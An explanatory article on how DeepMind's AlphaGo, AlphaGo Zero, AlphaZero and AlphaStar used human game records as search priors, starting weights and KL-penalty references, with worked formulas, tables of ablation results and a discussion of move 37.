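# Human game data in AlphaGo and AlphaStar: search priors, KL penalties, and why AlphaZero did without them

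## What are a policy, a search prior and a KL penalty?

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and AlphaStar are game-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, built between 2015 and 2019. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero play the board game Go, AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and AlphaStar plays the video game StarCraft II. AlphaGo learned partly from records of games between humans. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which came next, started from the rules alone and improved by playing against themselves. DeepMind then returned to human games for AlphaStar. Explaining these changes requires a few technical terms to describe what the human games were used for in each program.

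### The two games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever holds more of the board wins. White gets some extra points to compensate for moving second. Both players see the whole board, and nothing in the game is random.

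*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 turns. That gives roughly 10^360 possible games, compared with roughly 10^123 for chess, where the paper's figures are 35 moves and 80 turns. No computer can search them all, so a program has to reduce the depth of its search, by judging positions without playing them to the end, and the breadth, by ignoring most of the legal moves.

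StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which both players act at the same time. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, and spends them on buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see enemy units only where their own units can see them, so much of the map stays hidden.

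*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the main AlphaStar paper, reports that a StarCraft II game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again, which gives about 10^26 possible choices at every step. That number somewhat overstates the difficulty, since many of those choices differ only by a trivial shift of the target and lead to the same result. The harder problem is probably that an agent learns whether it won only after taking thousands of actions.

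A Go program can compute exactly what position each move leads to, so it can try out moves before choosing one. To do the same, a StarCraft program would have to estimate what the opponent is doing out of sight. AlphaStar does no such lookahead and acts directly on its network's output.

### Policies, values and ways of learning them

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation, usually written π(a|s) for action *a* in situation *s*. On an empty Go board, a policy might give 0.2 to each of four corner points and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other points. In all four programs, a neural network computes the policy.

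A value is the expected result of a game from a given position if both sides play by a given policy. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.5 means a 75% chance of winning. A value network estimates this number from a position.

Imitation learning produces a policy from recorded human play. The training program shows the network a situation from a human game and adjusts its weights so that the action the human chose becomes more probable. After millions of these adjustments, the network is a supervised policy, meaning a policy trained only to predict what human players did. The training doesn't take winning into account, so if players at some skill level make a certain mistake a third of the time, a supervised policy that predicts them perfectly also makes it a third of the time.

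In reinforcement learning, the agent plays, receives a reward, and shifts probability towards the actions that came before good rewards. The basic reward in these programs is the outcome of the game, and AlphaStar adds some others.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the agent plays against itself or an earlier version of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, traces the idea to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers built in 1992. Self-play automatically supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, but the agent can also cycle through strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that has learned to play rock will learn paper to beat itself, then scissors, then rock again, and may forget at each step how to beat what it used to play. StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in a cycle, so AlphaStar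 trained in a league, a population of current and frozen agents.

### Tree search and the search prior

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the lookahead method that AlphaGo and its successors in board games share. It grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position by repeating one cycle many times:

1. Walk down the tree from the current position, at each point taking the move that looks best on the results so far, with a bonus for moves that the search has neglected.
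2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add the new position to it.
3. Estimate who is winning there, using a value network, or a quick simulated game to the end, or both.
4. Carry the estimate back up the path and update the average score of every move on it.

When time runs out, the program typically plays the move it has visited most.

A search prior is the probability given to a move before any search has happened. It affects how soon and how often the search examines that move through the bonus in step 1. The selection rule, PUCT, makes this bonus proportional to the prior and shrinks it as the move accumulates visits. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training. Spread evenly over 250 legal moves, these would give each move about six visits, leaving almost nothing for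 looking further ahead. With a good prior, most of the simulations go to a handful of plausible moves.

AlphaGo's search prior came from a supervised policy trained on human games, but a program can also learn its prior without human data. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its prior comes from a network that starts with random weights and learns from the program's own searches.

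### Elo and MMR

Strength in these papers is a rating, and only differences between ratings mean anything. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that player A beats player B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where R is each player's rating. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 230 points gives 79%.

StarCraft II's online ladder uses its own rating scale, MMR (match-making rating). In the open-access manuscript of the AlphaStar paper, Vinyals and colleagues calculate the win probability by dividing the rating gap by about 568 and applying the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A 200-point lead gives a win probability of about 64%, and a 568-point lead gives 84%. A gain of a few hundred points is therefore a smaller improvement in MMR than in Go's Elo.

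The zero point is also arbitrary. The AlphaGo team anchored its scale to the rating of Fan Hui, a professional Go player. The AlphaStar team also had an internal Elo scale, and in the experiments that removed one component at a time, it gave a bot that never acts a rating of zero. An Elo of 1,500 on one team's scale therefore can't be compared with 1,500 on the other's.

### KL divergence and the KL penalty

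To hold an agent near human play, a designer needs a number for how far one policy has moved from another. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two policies *p* and *q* over the same actions in the same situation,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The result is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

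KL divergence behaves like a distance in some ways, but the order of the two policies matters. Take a situation with two actions, attack and expand. Let *p* choose each half the time, so p = (0.5, 0.5), and let *q* strongly prefer to attack, so q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

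The formula weights each disagreement by the action's probability under the policy written first, so the divergence is large when that policy often does something the other almost never does. KL(human‖learner) therefore penalizes the learner for giving up actions that humans take, while KL(learner‖human) penalizes it for taking actions that humans don't.

The gap is easier to see with three actions. Suppose human players attack in 49.95% of games, expand in another 49.95%, and try something unusual in the remaining 0.1%.

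| What the learner does | Its probabilities (attack, expand, odd) | KL(human‖learner) | KL(learner‖human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost stops expanding | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.68 |
| Takes up the odd action half the time | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

The KL(learner‖human) penalty is fairly small if an agent settles on a single human habit, but large if it takes actions that humans almost never take. Under KL(human‖learner), the agent can add new actions with little penalty as long as it still gives reasonable probability to the full range of actions humans take.

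Imitation learning is a special case of minimising KL divergence. A recorded human move can be treated as a policy *p* that puts probability 1 on the action the player took. The KL divergence is then −ln q(a), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that action. It is 0.69 nats if the network gave the action a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave 0.01. Maximising the likelihood of human moves, as Silver, Huang and colleagues describe for AlphaGo's network, is therefore the same objective as minimising a KL divergence from human actions, as Vinyals and colleagues describe for AlphaStar's.

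A KL penalty discourages a policy from moving away from a fixed reference policy during reinforcement learning. The agent is trained to maximize its reward minus a constant times the KL divergence between its policy and the reference. The larger the constant, the closer the policy stays to the reference, and at zero there is no penalty. In AlphaStar, the reference is the supervised policy, so the penalty grows as the agent departs from imitated human play.

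### Four uses of human games

"Trained on human data" can mean at least four things, and the programs combine them differently.

Human games can supply starting weights. A designer trains a network to predict human moves, copies it, and improves the copy through self-play. AlphaGo and AlphaStar both used human games this way. A Go network that can already defend a corner doesn't have to learn this from random play. But nothing in this method keeps the network close to human play once self-play begins, so training on rewards can move it far away.

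Human games can supply a search prior. If an opponent threatens to capture a large group, human players nearly always respond, so a prior learned from their games makes the search try rescuing moves early and a quiet move across the board late. The search can still choose another move if the rescue scores badly. Of the two systems, only AlphaGo used human games this way, because AlphaStar has no search.

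Human game data can define the reference policy in a KL penalty. Suppose a StarCraft agent in training finds that sending all its workers to attack in the first minute beats its current opponent. Human players rarely do that, so a penalty of the form KL(learner‖human) grows as the agent adopts the habit, and the habit survives only if it wins enough extra games to outweigh the penalty. The penalty applies throughout training but not when the finished agent plays a match, so it affects the match only through the trained weights.

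Human games can also provide a strategy to condition on, when the network receives a description of a human plan as an extra input. AlphaStar used a statistic, *z*, that summarises one human game: the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared. From the same opening position, the agent should build flying units if *z* comes from a game with early flying units, and a ground army if *z* comes from a game with a ground attack. During training, AlphaStar also earned extra reward for matching the plan. In its rated games against humans, it received no *z* and chose its own strategy.

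### From AlphaGo to AlphaStar

| Date | Event | Human games in training? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0; the paper follows in January 2016 | Yes |
| March 2016 | A later AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | Yes |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master beats top professionals 60–0 in online games | Yes |
| October 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero | No |
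| December 2017 | First AlphaZero paper, covering chess, shogi and Go | No |
| December 2018 | Full AlphaZero paper | No |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II | Yes |

The systems in the table move away from human data up to 2018, but DeepMind returned to it with AlphaStar. In announcing AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The full AlphaZero results (Silver, 2018) appeared in *Science* on 7 December 2018, the same month that a preliminary AlphaStar won all ten games of two five-game series against professional players. David Silver led the AlphaGo Zero work and co-led AlphaStar, so the return to human games can't have come from ignorance of the alternative. DeepMind explained in its 2019 announcement that the problem was exploration. StarCraft has so many possible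 actions that a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies, even with strong self-play and a league.

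## How did AlphaGo use human games to guide its search?

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 chose its moves by tree search, using trained components to propose moves and judge positions. Silver and colleagues first trained the supervised policy, then refined a copy of it through self-play, and finally trained a value network on games that the refined copy finished. They separately trained a small, fast predictor of human moves to play out simulated games.

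### The supervised policy

The team took 160,000 games from KGS, an online Go server, by players whom the server ranked between 6 and 9 dan, which are high grades. From these games they extracted 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move the human chose. Handicap games, in which the weaker player gets extra stones at the start, made up 35.4% of the games. The team set aside the first million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest, using all eight rotations and reflections of each position.

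The network has 13 layers. Its input describes each point of the board in 48 ways, including the colour of any stone there, how recently a player placed it, and how many empty points its group touches. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

On the test positions, the network's favourite move was the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. The network that played Fan Hui was slightly less accurate, at 55.4%. The 57.0% figure comes from a larger network whose predictions the team averaged over all eight orientations of the board, and this made it more than ten times slower. The team also tested alternative networks against the match version, first choosing moves directly and then inside AlphaGo's search:

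| Network | Human moves predicted | Time per position | Wins without search | Wins inside AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match size, only 4 input features | 47.6% | 4.8 ms | 25% | 15% |
| Match version | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| Larger | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| Larger, averaged over 8 orientations | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

The first two networks are equally fast, and the one that predicts human moves better is much stronger inside the search. The weaker one also gets less information about the board, so its worse predictions may not explain the whole difference in strength. In the last row, the best predictor of human moves wins only 5% of its games because it is slow and holds up the search.

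### Refining the policy through self-play

To correct the human mistakes in the supervised policy, the team copied that policy's weights into a new network and trained the new network to win. We'll call the trained network the reinforced policy.

The reinforced policy played against earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from a pool. The pool started with the supervised policy and gained a new member every 500 rounds. After each game, the training program replayed the moves and changed the weights ρ in the direction

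$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t|s_t)}{\partial \rho}\,\bigl(z_t - v(s_t)\bigr)$$

Here $p_\rho(a_t|s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the move it played, $z_t$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v(s_t)$ is an estimate of the expected result, used to make the updates less noisy. The team set $v$ to zero on its first pass through the pipeline. A move becomes more probable if its game went better than expected and less probable if it went worse. Training lasted one day and covered 1.28 million games.

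Silver and colleagues describe no KL penalty in this stage. Human games determined only the starting weights and the first opponent. The team doesn't report how far the policy then moved from human play.

The reinforced policy won more than 80% of its games against the supervised policy. Without search, it also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, contrasts this with a supervised network that won only 11% against Pachi, but that was an earlier network. In the AlphaGo team's tournament, the supervised policy won 55% against Pachi without search, even though Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move. Self-play training helped, but by less than the jump from 11% to 85% suggests.

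*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economic analysis of game-playing programs, points out that a policy selected for beating the supervised policy will not necessarily do better against other opponents. The result against Pachi makes this less of a concern, because Pachi works very differently from either network.

### The value network and the rollouts

The AlphaGo team trained a value network to predict the winner from positions in human games on KGS, but the network memorised game results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network could predict the winner by recognising the game instead of evaluating the position.

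The team fixed this by generating over 30 million new games and taking one position from each. Each game had three stages:

1. The program picked a random number U between 1 and 450, and the supervised policy played the first U − 1 moves for both sides.
2. The program played one legal move completely at random.
3. The reinforced policy played both sides to the end.

The value network learned to predict the final result from the position just after the random move. Its error was now 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so it had mostly stopped memorising. It estimates how well the policy trained by reinforcement learning would do from positions reached mostly by imitating human play.

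AlphaGo also judged positions with rollouts, which are simulated games played to the end. A network that takes milliseconds per move is too slow for this, so the team trained a simple rollout policy on 8 million positions from human games on Tygem, another Go server. The policy used only small patterns of stones around the candidate move and the previous move. It predicted the human move 24.2% of the time but took only 2 microseconds to choose a move.

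AlphaGo also has a tree policy, which is similar to the rollout policy but uses more features. It supplies temporary priors for new positions in the search until a GPU returns the supervised policy's probabilities.

Human games therefore reached the match program by several routes:

| Component | Where human games come in | What it does during a match |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 28.4 million KGS positions | Supplies the search prior |
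| Tree policy | Presumably server games, as for the rollout policy | Supplies temporary priors |
| Rollout policy | 8 million Tygem positions | Plays simulated games, which give half of each evaluation |
| Reinforced policy | Starting weights and first opponent | Nothing directly |
| Value network | Opening moves of its training games, and the ancestry of the policy that finished them | Gives the other half of each evaluation |

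AlphaGo used the reinforced policy only to train the value network (*Neural Networks for Chess*, 2022).

### How the prior directs the search

At every position in its tree, AlphaGo's search follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers, $Q(s,a) + u(s,a)$. The second is the PUCT bonus:

$$u(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move *a*, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).
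- $P(s,a)$ is the search prior.
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried move *a* from this position.
- $\sum_b N(s,b)$ is the number of visits to all moves from this position. Its square root makes the bonus of a neglected move grow slowly while the search is busy elsewhere.
- $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the bonus counts relative to the evaluations. AlphaGo used 5 against Fan Hui.

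Suppose a position has two moves, A with a prior of 0.9999 and B with a prior of 0.0001, and the search credits both with the same value. The values then cancel, and so do the constant and the square root, which are the same for both moves. After *n* visits to A and none to B, the search switches to B when

$$0.0001 > \frac{0.9999}{1+n}$$

This first holds at n = 9,999, so the search spends about 10,000 simulations on A before trying B once. This number hardly changes if many moves share the remaining 0.9999, because the search visits those moves in proportion to their priors before trying B.

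The wait depends on the difference in value between the two moves. If A's average is 0.1 higher than the value credited to B, a difference of five percentage points in winning probability, the search first tries B after about 58,000 simulations, compared with about 1,700 if A's average is 0.1 lower.

Once the search has tried B, the evaluations can outweigh the prior. A low prior means the search needs more simulations to discover a move, but it doesn't lower the move's score. Suppose B turns out to be worth 0.2 more than A after the first 10,000 simulations. A's bonus by then is only about 0.05, too small to make up the difference, so B receives every simulation from that point and overtakes A in visits after roughly 10,000 more. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which would now be B.

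AlphaGo adjusted the supervised policy's probabilities before using them as the search prior. The preprint by Silver and colleagues describes the prior as $p_\sigma^\beta$, "with a softmax temperature set to β", and the published parameters give β = 0.67. This description can be read in two opposite ways. If β is an exponent, as the notation suggests, the program raises each probability to the power 0.67 and rescales, which flattens the prior. If β is a temperature in the usual sense, the program divides the network's raw scores by 0.67, which sharpens the prior and is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1.49 and rescaling.

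In the example with equal values, flattening brings B's first visit forward to about 480 simulations, while sharpening delays it to about 930,000. The single-machine program ran 40 search threads, each of which could play about 1,000 rollouts per second from an empty board, so five seconds of thinking would allow roughly 200,000 simulations. With flattening, AlphaGo would try a one-in-10,000 move almost immediately, but with sharpening it would normally never reach it. The text doesn't make clear which one AlphaGo used.

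Google's announcement for general readers, *AlphaGo* (2016), described this search as "much more human-like than previous approaches" because Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had examined thousands of times more positions. The comparison is about how selective the search is, and a selective search can still choose moves that humans wouldn't.

### Why did the weaker player make the better prior?

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better with the supervised policy as its prior than with the reinforced policy, even though the reinforced policy was the better Go player. They wrote that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move. They give no rating or win rate for this comparison. The textbook *Learning to Play* calls the choice "curious", *Neural Networks for Chess* calls it odd,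 and both describe the explanation as a conjecture.

This explanation fits how the search works. Suppose two moves win 52% and 51% of the time, and strong human players choose each about equally often. A supervised policy gives both a probability of about 0.5. Under reinforcement learning, shifting probability to the 52% move raises the expected result, so training pushes the policy towards always playing it. This slightly helps a policy that plays without search. But if the probabilities reach 0.999 and 0.001, a search that uses them as a prior will spend about 1,000 simulations on the first move before trying the second. If the 51% estimate was too low, the search will be slow to correct it.

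This explains AlphaGo's result only if the reinforced policy was narrower than the supervised one and did worse because of it. There is reasonable evidence that it was narrower. Silver and colleagues explain that the supervised policy plays the opening moves of the value network's training games because it is one of the "noisier distributions" that add variety.

Experiments on other board games also suggest that a policy can become narrower and stronger at the same time. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, compared two ways of training a policy from tree search. One taught the policy to reproduce how often the search visited each move. The other rewarded it for choosing moves with high estimated values. The value-trained policies spread their probability over fewer moves and played at least as well as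 the others, in some games significantly better. But these policies were much simpler than AlphaGo's networks, and their training objective differed from AlphaGo's.

The evidence that narrowness caused the worse search is weaker. Silver and colleagues don't report the direct test, which would be to flatten the reinforced policy's probabilities and see whether it then matched the supervised policy as a prior. They also don't say whether they chose β separately for each policy, so the setting may have favored the supervised one.

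The reinforced policy may also have ranked moves poorly because its training credited or blamed every move in a game for the final result, which is a very noisy signal of any one move's quality. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced Expert Iteration, in which a network learns to imitate the moves found by a tree search and then guides the next round of searches. In the board game Hex, it clearly outperformed a variant of REINFORCE, the algorithm that AlphaGo's team used for self-play.

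The Hex experiment suggests that the training target matters a great deal, but it didn't compare either method with human data, so it can't show what went wrong in AlphaGo. AlphaGo's result is evidence that imitating humans gave a better prior than one day of learning from wins and losses, but it doesn't establish that human games are a better source of priors than self-play. AlphaGo Zero, which learned its prior from its own searches, later beat the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol.

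However, AlphaGo played better with a value network trained to predict the results of the reinforced policy's games than with one trained on the supervised policy's games. This fits the two networks' different roles. The prior only has to rank good moves near the top, but a value estimate depends on how well the policy plays the rest of the game. If the supervised policy often loses from winning endgame positions, a value network trained on its games will underrate those positions.

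### What was the policy network worth?

Silver and colleagues measured each component's contribution by removing it and playing a tournament at five seconds per move. All these versions ran on a single machine.

| Source of the prior | Value network and rollouts | Value network only | Rollouts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 2,890 | 2,177 | 2,416 |
| Tree policy | 2,077 | 1,655 | 1,457 |

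The full program rated 2,890 Elo, and removing the supervised policy lowered its rating by 813 points to 2,077, a gap that gives the full program an expected win rate of about 99%. Removing the policy lowered the rating by 522 points when the program evaluated positions with only the value network, and by 959 when it used only rollouts. The supervised policy alone, without search, rated 1,517, slightly above the program that searched with rollouts and the tree policy.

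The 813-point gap does not isolate the value of human data, because the program rated 2,077 still used a great deal of it. Its rollout policy came from the Tygem games, its value network came from the same pipeline, and the simpler predictor that replaced the supervised tree policy had presumably learned from human games too. A program with no human data might have done far worse with the methods of 2015, in which case the gap understates what the human games contributed.

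But the gap also reflects the difference between a 13-layer network and a simple pattern matcher, some of which would remain wherever the training data came from. A deep network that had learned a good prior from self-play might have recovered much of the 813 points, but the tournament included no such program. The team also gave the value network eight GPUs when the policy network was absent and six when it was present. This favours the version without the policy network, so the measured gap is probably slightly too small.

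The experiment shows that AlphaGo depended heavily on a good prior, but also that its other components were strong. Even with a rating of 2,077, the program ranked above Crazy Stone, the best commercial program in the tournament, which rated 1,929.

### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, in open space, as Hurley (2025) recounts in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Players usually make shoulder hits closer to the edge, and commentators thought this one was a mistake. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report calls it the apparent turning point of the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that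 about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

Just after the match, DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that, "based on our data", a human would play the move one time in 10,000. In a Google Arts & Culture exhibit, Fan Hui, who advised the team after losing to AlphaGo himself, attributed the number to AlphaGo's calculations. Neither account specifies which network produced it, but the supervised policy is the likely source because it was trained to predict human moves.

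If so, move 37 is close to the worked example above, with a prior of 0.0001. The search would have explored the move very little at first. Once it had tried the move, the value network and the rollouts must have rated the resulting positions highly enough for the search to keep simulating it, until it had more visits than the conventional alternatives. The exact number of simulations is unknown and depends on how β changed the prior, on the values of the other moves, and on settings that may have changed between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches.

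In the documentary *AlphaGo*, quoted by Hurley, David Silver says the program "went beyond its human guide", which is a fair summary of the mechanism. Fan Hui's description in the exhibit of AlphaGo's decisions as free of the tradition and teaching of human play is too strong for this version, because its prior directed the search to conventional moves first. The search found move 37 despite the human data because it had enough simulations to overcome the move's low prior and an independent way to evaluate what it found.

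Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move, the 78th, which Google's post gives the same one-in-10,000 chance. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the AlphaGo team, told Hurley that the team spent the next day looking for a bug and found none. AlphaGo's search uses the same kind of prior for both players, but a low prior is more dangerous for an opponent's move because the reply lies deeper in the tree, where fewer simulations arrive. If only 2,000 simulations reach the position before a strong reply with a prior of 0.0001, the search may never try that reply, and it will overrate the move that allows it. This may have happened before move 78, although the published accounts of the match don't confirm it.

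## Why did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero drop human data?

AlphaGo's team used a human prior because it worked better than a policy trained for a day on wins and losses. For AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, the team used self-play to train the network on its own tree search at each move, as well as on who won the game. This gave the network a strong prior without any human games.

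### The case against expert data

The AlphaGo Zero paper argues that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data may limit how well a system trained on it can perform. A system that learns from its own experience can in principle exceed human ability, and it can work in fields where there are no experts to imitate.

Cost and availability weren't problems in Go, where KGS had already supplied 29.4 million positions. They matter more in the areas DeepMind hoped to work on next. Silver and Hassabis mention protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials, none of which has a large archive of recorded expert games.

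The argument relevant to Go is that human data limits how strong a program can become. This clearly applies to pure imitation, since more training on the same games won't remove the players' mistakes. But AlphaGo also used search and a value network, which enabled it to beat Lee Sedol even though its prior came from amateur games. If human data held AlphaGo back, it must have done so less directly, either by steering the search towards conventional moves or by leaving habits in the weights that self-play never removed.

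### A search that trains its own prior

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs. For each position it computes move probabilities *p* and a value *v*. The 48 descriptions of each point that AlphaGo's policy network used are gone, and the new network sees only where the stones stood over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. It starts with random weights, and training then repeats this cycle:

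1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, using *p* as the search prior and *v* to judge new positions. There are no rollouts.
2. It converts the visit counts at the current position into search probabilities π and picks its move from them.
3. When a game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, again +1 or −1.
4. The training program takes positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that *p* moves towards π and *v* moves towards *z*.
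5. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

The training program carries out step 4 by minimising

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in predicting the result, and the last penalises large weights θ. The middle term equals KL(π‖p) plus a quantity that doesn't depend on the network, so minimising it moves the network's policy towards the search's. The middle term is the same objective as in imitation learning, with the search in place of the human player.

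Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search finds that the second leads to better positions. It might visit the moves 400, 1,120 and 80 times, which gives search probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network's policy is 0.34 nats away from these probabilities, which are its training target, and training shrinks that gap. When a similar position comes up later, the search starts with a prior nearer 0.7 on the second move and can use more of its simulations on the positions that follow it, which should produce a better target.

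This fixes a weakness in AlphaGo's self-play stage, where a good move became less probable whenever it occurred in a lost game. The search compares the moves in each position directly, so a good move can gain probability whatever the game's result. For the first 30 moves of a game, the search probabilities are also proportional to visits, so two moves of nearly equal value can both keep a substantial share. AlphaGo's reinforced policy may have lost this balance between similar moves.

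This depends on the search choosing better moves than the network that guides it, and Silver and colleagues report that it usually does. In the finished program, the network rated 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

### Noise at the root

A loop like this can reinforce the network's blind spots. If the network gives a good move a prior of 0.0001, a search of 1,600 simulations will probably never try it. The move then gets no visits, and training pushes its probability even lower.

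To prevent this, the program mixes random noise into the prior at the root of the tree, which is the position where it has to choose a move:

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

The numbers η add up to 1 and come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which gives almost nothing to most moves and a large share to a few. In a position with 250 legal moves, two or three moves on average each get more than a tenth of the noise. If the neglected move gets a share of 0.2, its prior rises from 0.0001 to about 0.05. In the two-move example from the last section, where both moves have equal values, the search would then try it after about 20 simulations instead of about 10,000.

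The search drops the move after a few visits if it scores badly, but if it scores well, it gets more visits and training raises its prior for future games. The noise applies only at the root of the search tree, but every position that arises in a self-play game becomes the root in turn.

### Self-play against imitation

To compare self-play with human data, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the KGS games for three days. They then tested how well each network predicted professional games from another collection, GoKifu:

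| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A block here is a group of layers, so the 40-block network is about twice as deep.

The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours while remaining worse at predicting human moves. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The figures support only a modest version of that claim, because a network that had never seen a human game picked the professional's move from some 250 legal moves about half the time. The larger self-taught network also agreed with professionals more often than the smaller one.

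The paper's main text also claims that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but the table of errors reproduced above shows the opposite. One likely reason for the human-trained network's larger error is that the team gave the value error only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games, to stop the network from memorising results as AlphaGo's first value network had done.

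This is good evidence that self-play beats imitation when the architecture is the same. It doesn't show whether human games are a useful starting point, because the human-trained network was never trained further through self-play. That network also had far less data to learn from. The KGS dataset was fixed, while the three-day self-play run generated 4.9 million games, or roughly 700 million positions at 150 moves per game, and those games improved as the network did.

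### What the matches can show about human data

AlphaGo Zero played two 100-game matches under the time controls of the Lee Sedol match. The 20-block version, after three days of training, beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The 40-block version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 after 40 days. Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament at five seconds per move:

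| Program | Elo | Hardware in play | Human games in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | No |

TPUs (tensor processing units) are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee can't be credited to dropping human data alone, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older type of network. To measure how much the network mattered, the team trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and put each into AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing the plain convolutional layers with residual blocks, which add each block's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train, gained over 600 Elo. Merging the separate policy and value networks into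 one gained around another 600.

Taken at face value, a lead of 1,200 points gives a player a 99.9% chance of winning each game and about a 90% chance of winning 100 in a row. The architecture alone could therefore explain the score. This estimate is rough, because ratings from games between closely related programs tend to exaggerate differences, but it's enough to show that the match provides little evidence about the effect of human data.

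AlphaGo Master is a much better comparison. It used AlphaGo Zero's architecture, learning algorithm and tree search, but began from a network trained on human games. The difference of 327 Elo gives AlphaGo Zero an expected win rate of 87%, close to the 89% it achieved in the match. Several things still differed between the two:

| | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Learned from human games | Random |
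| Input | Handcrafted features, as in AlphaGo Lee | Stones, recent history and whose turn it is |
| Rollouts | Yes, as in AlphaGo Lee | No |
| Network size | Not stated | 40 residual blocks |
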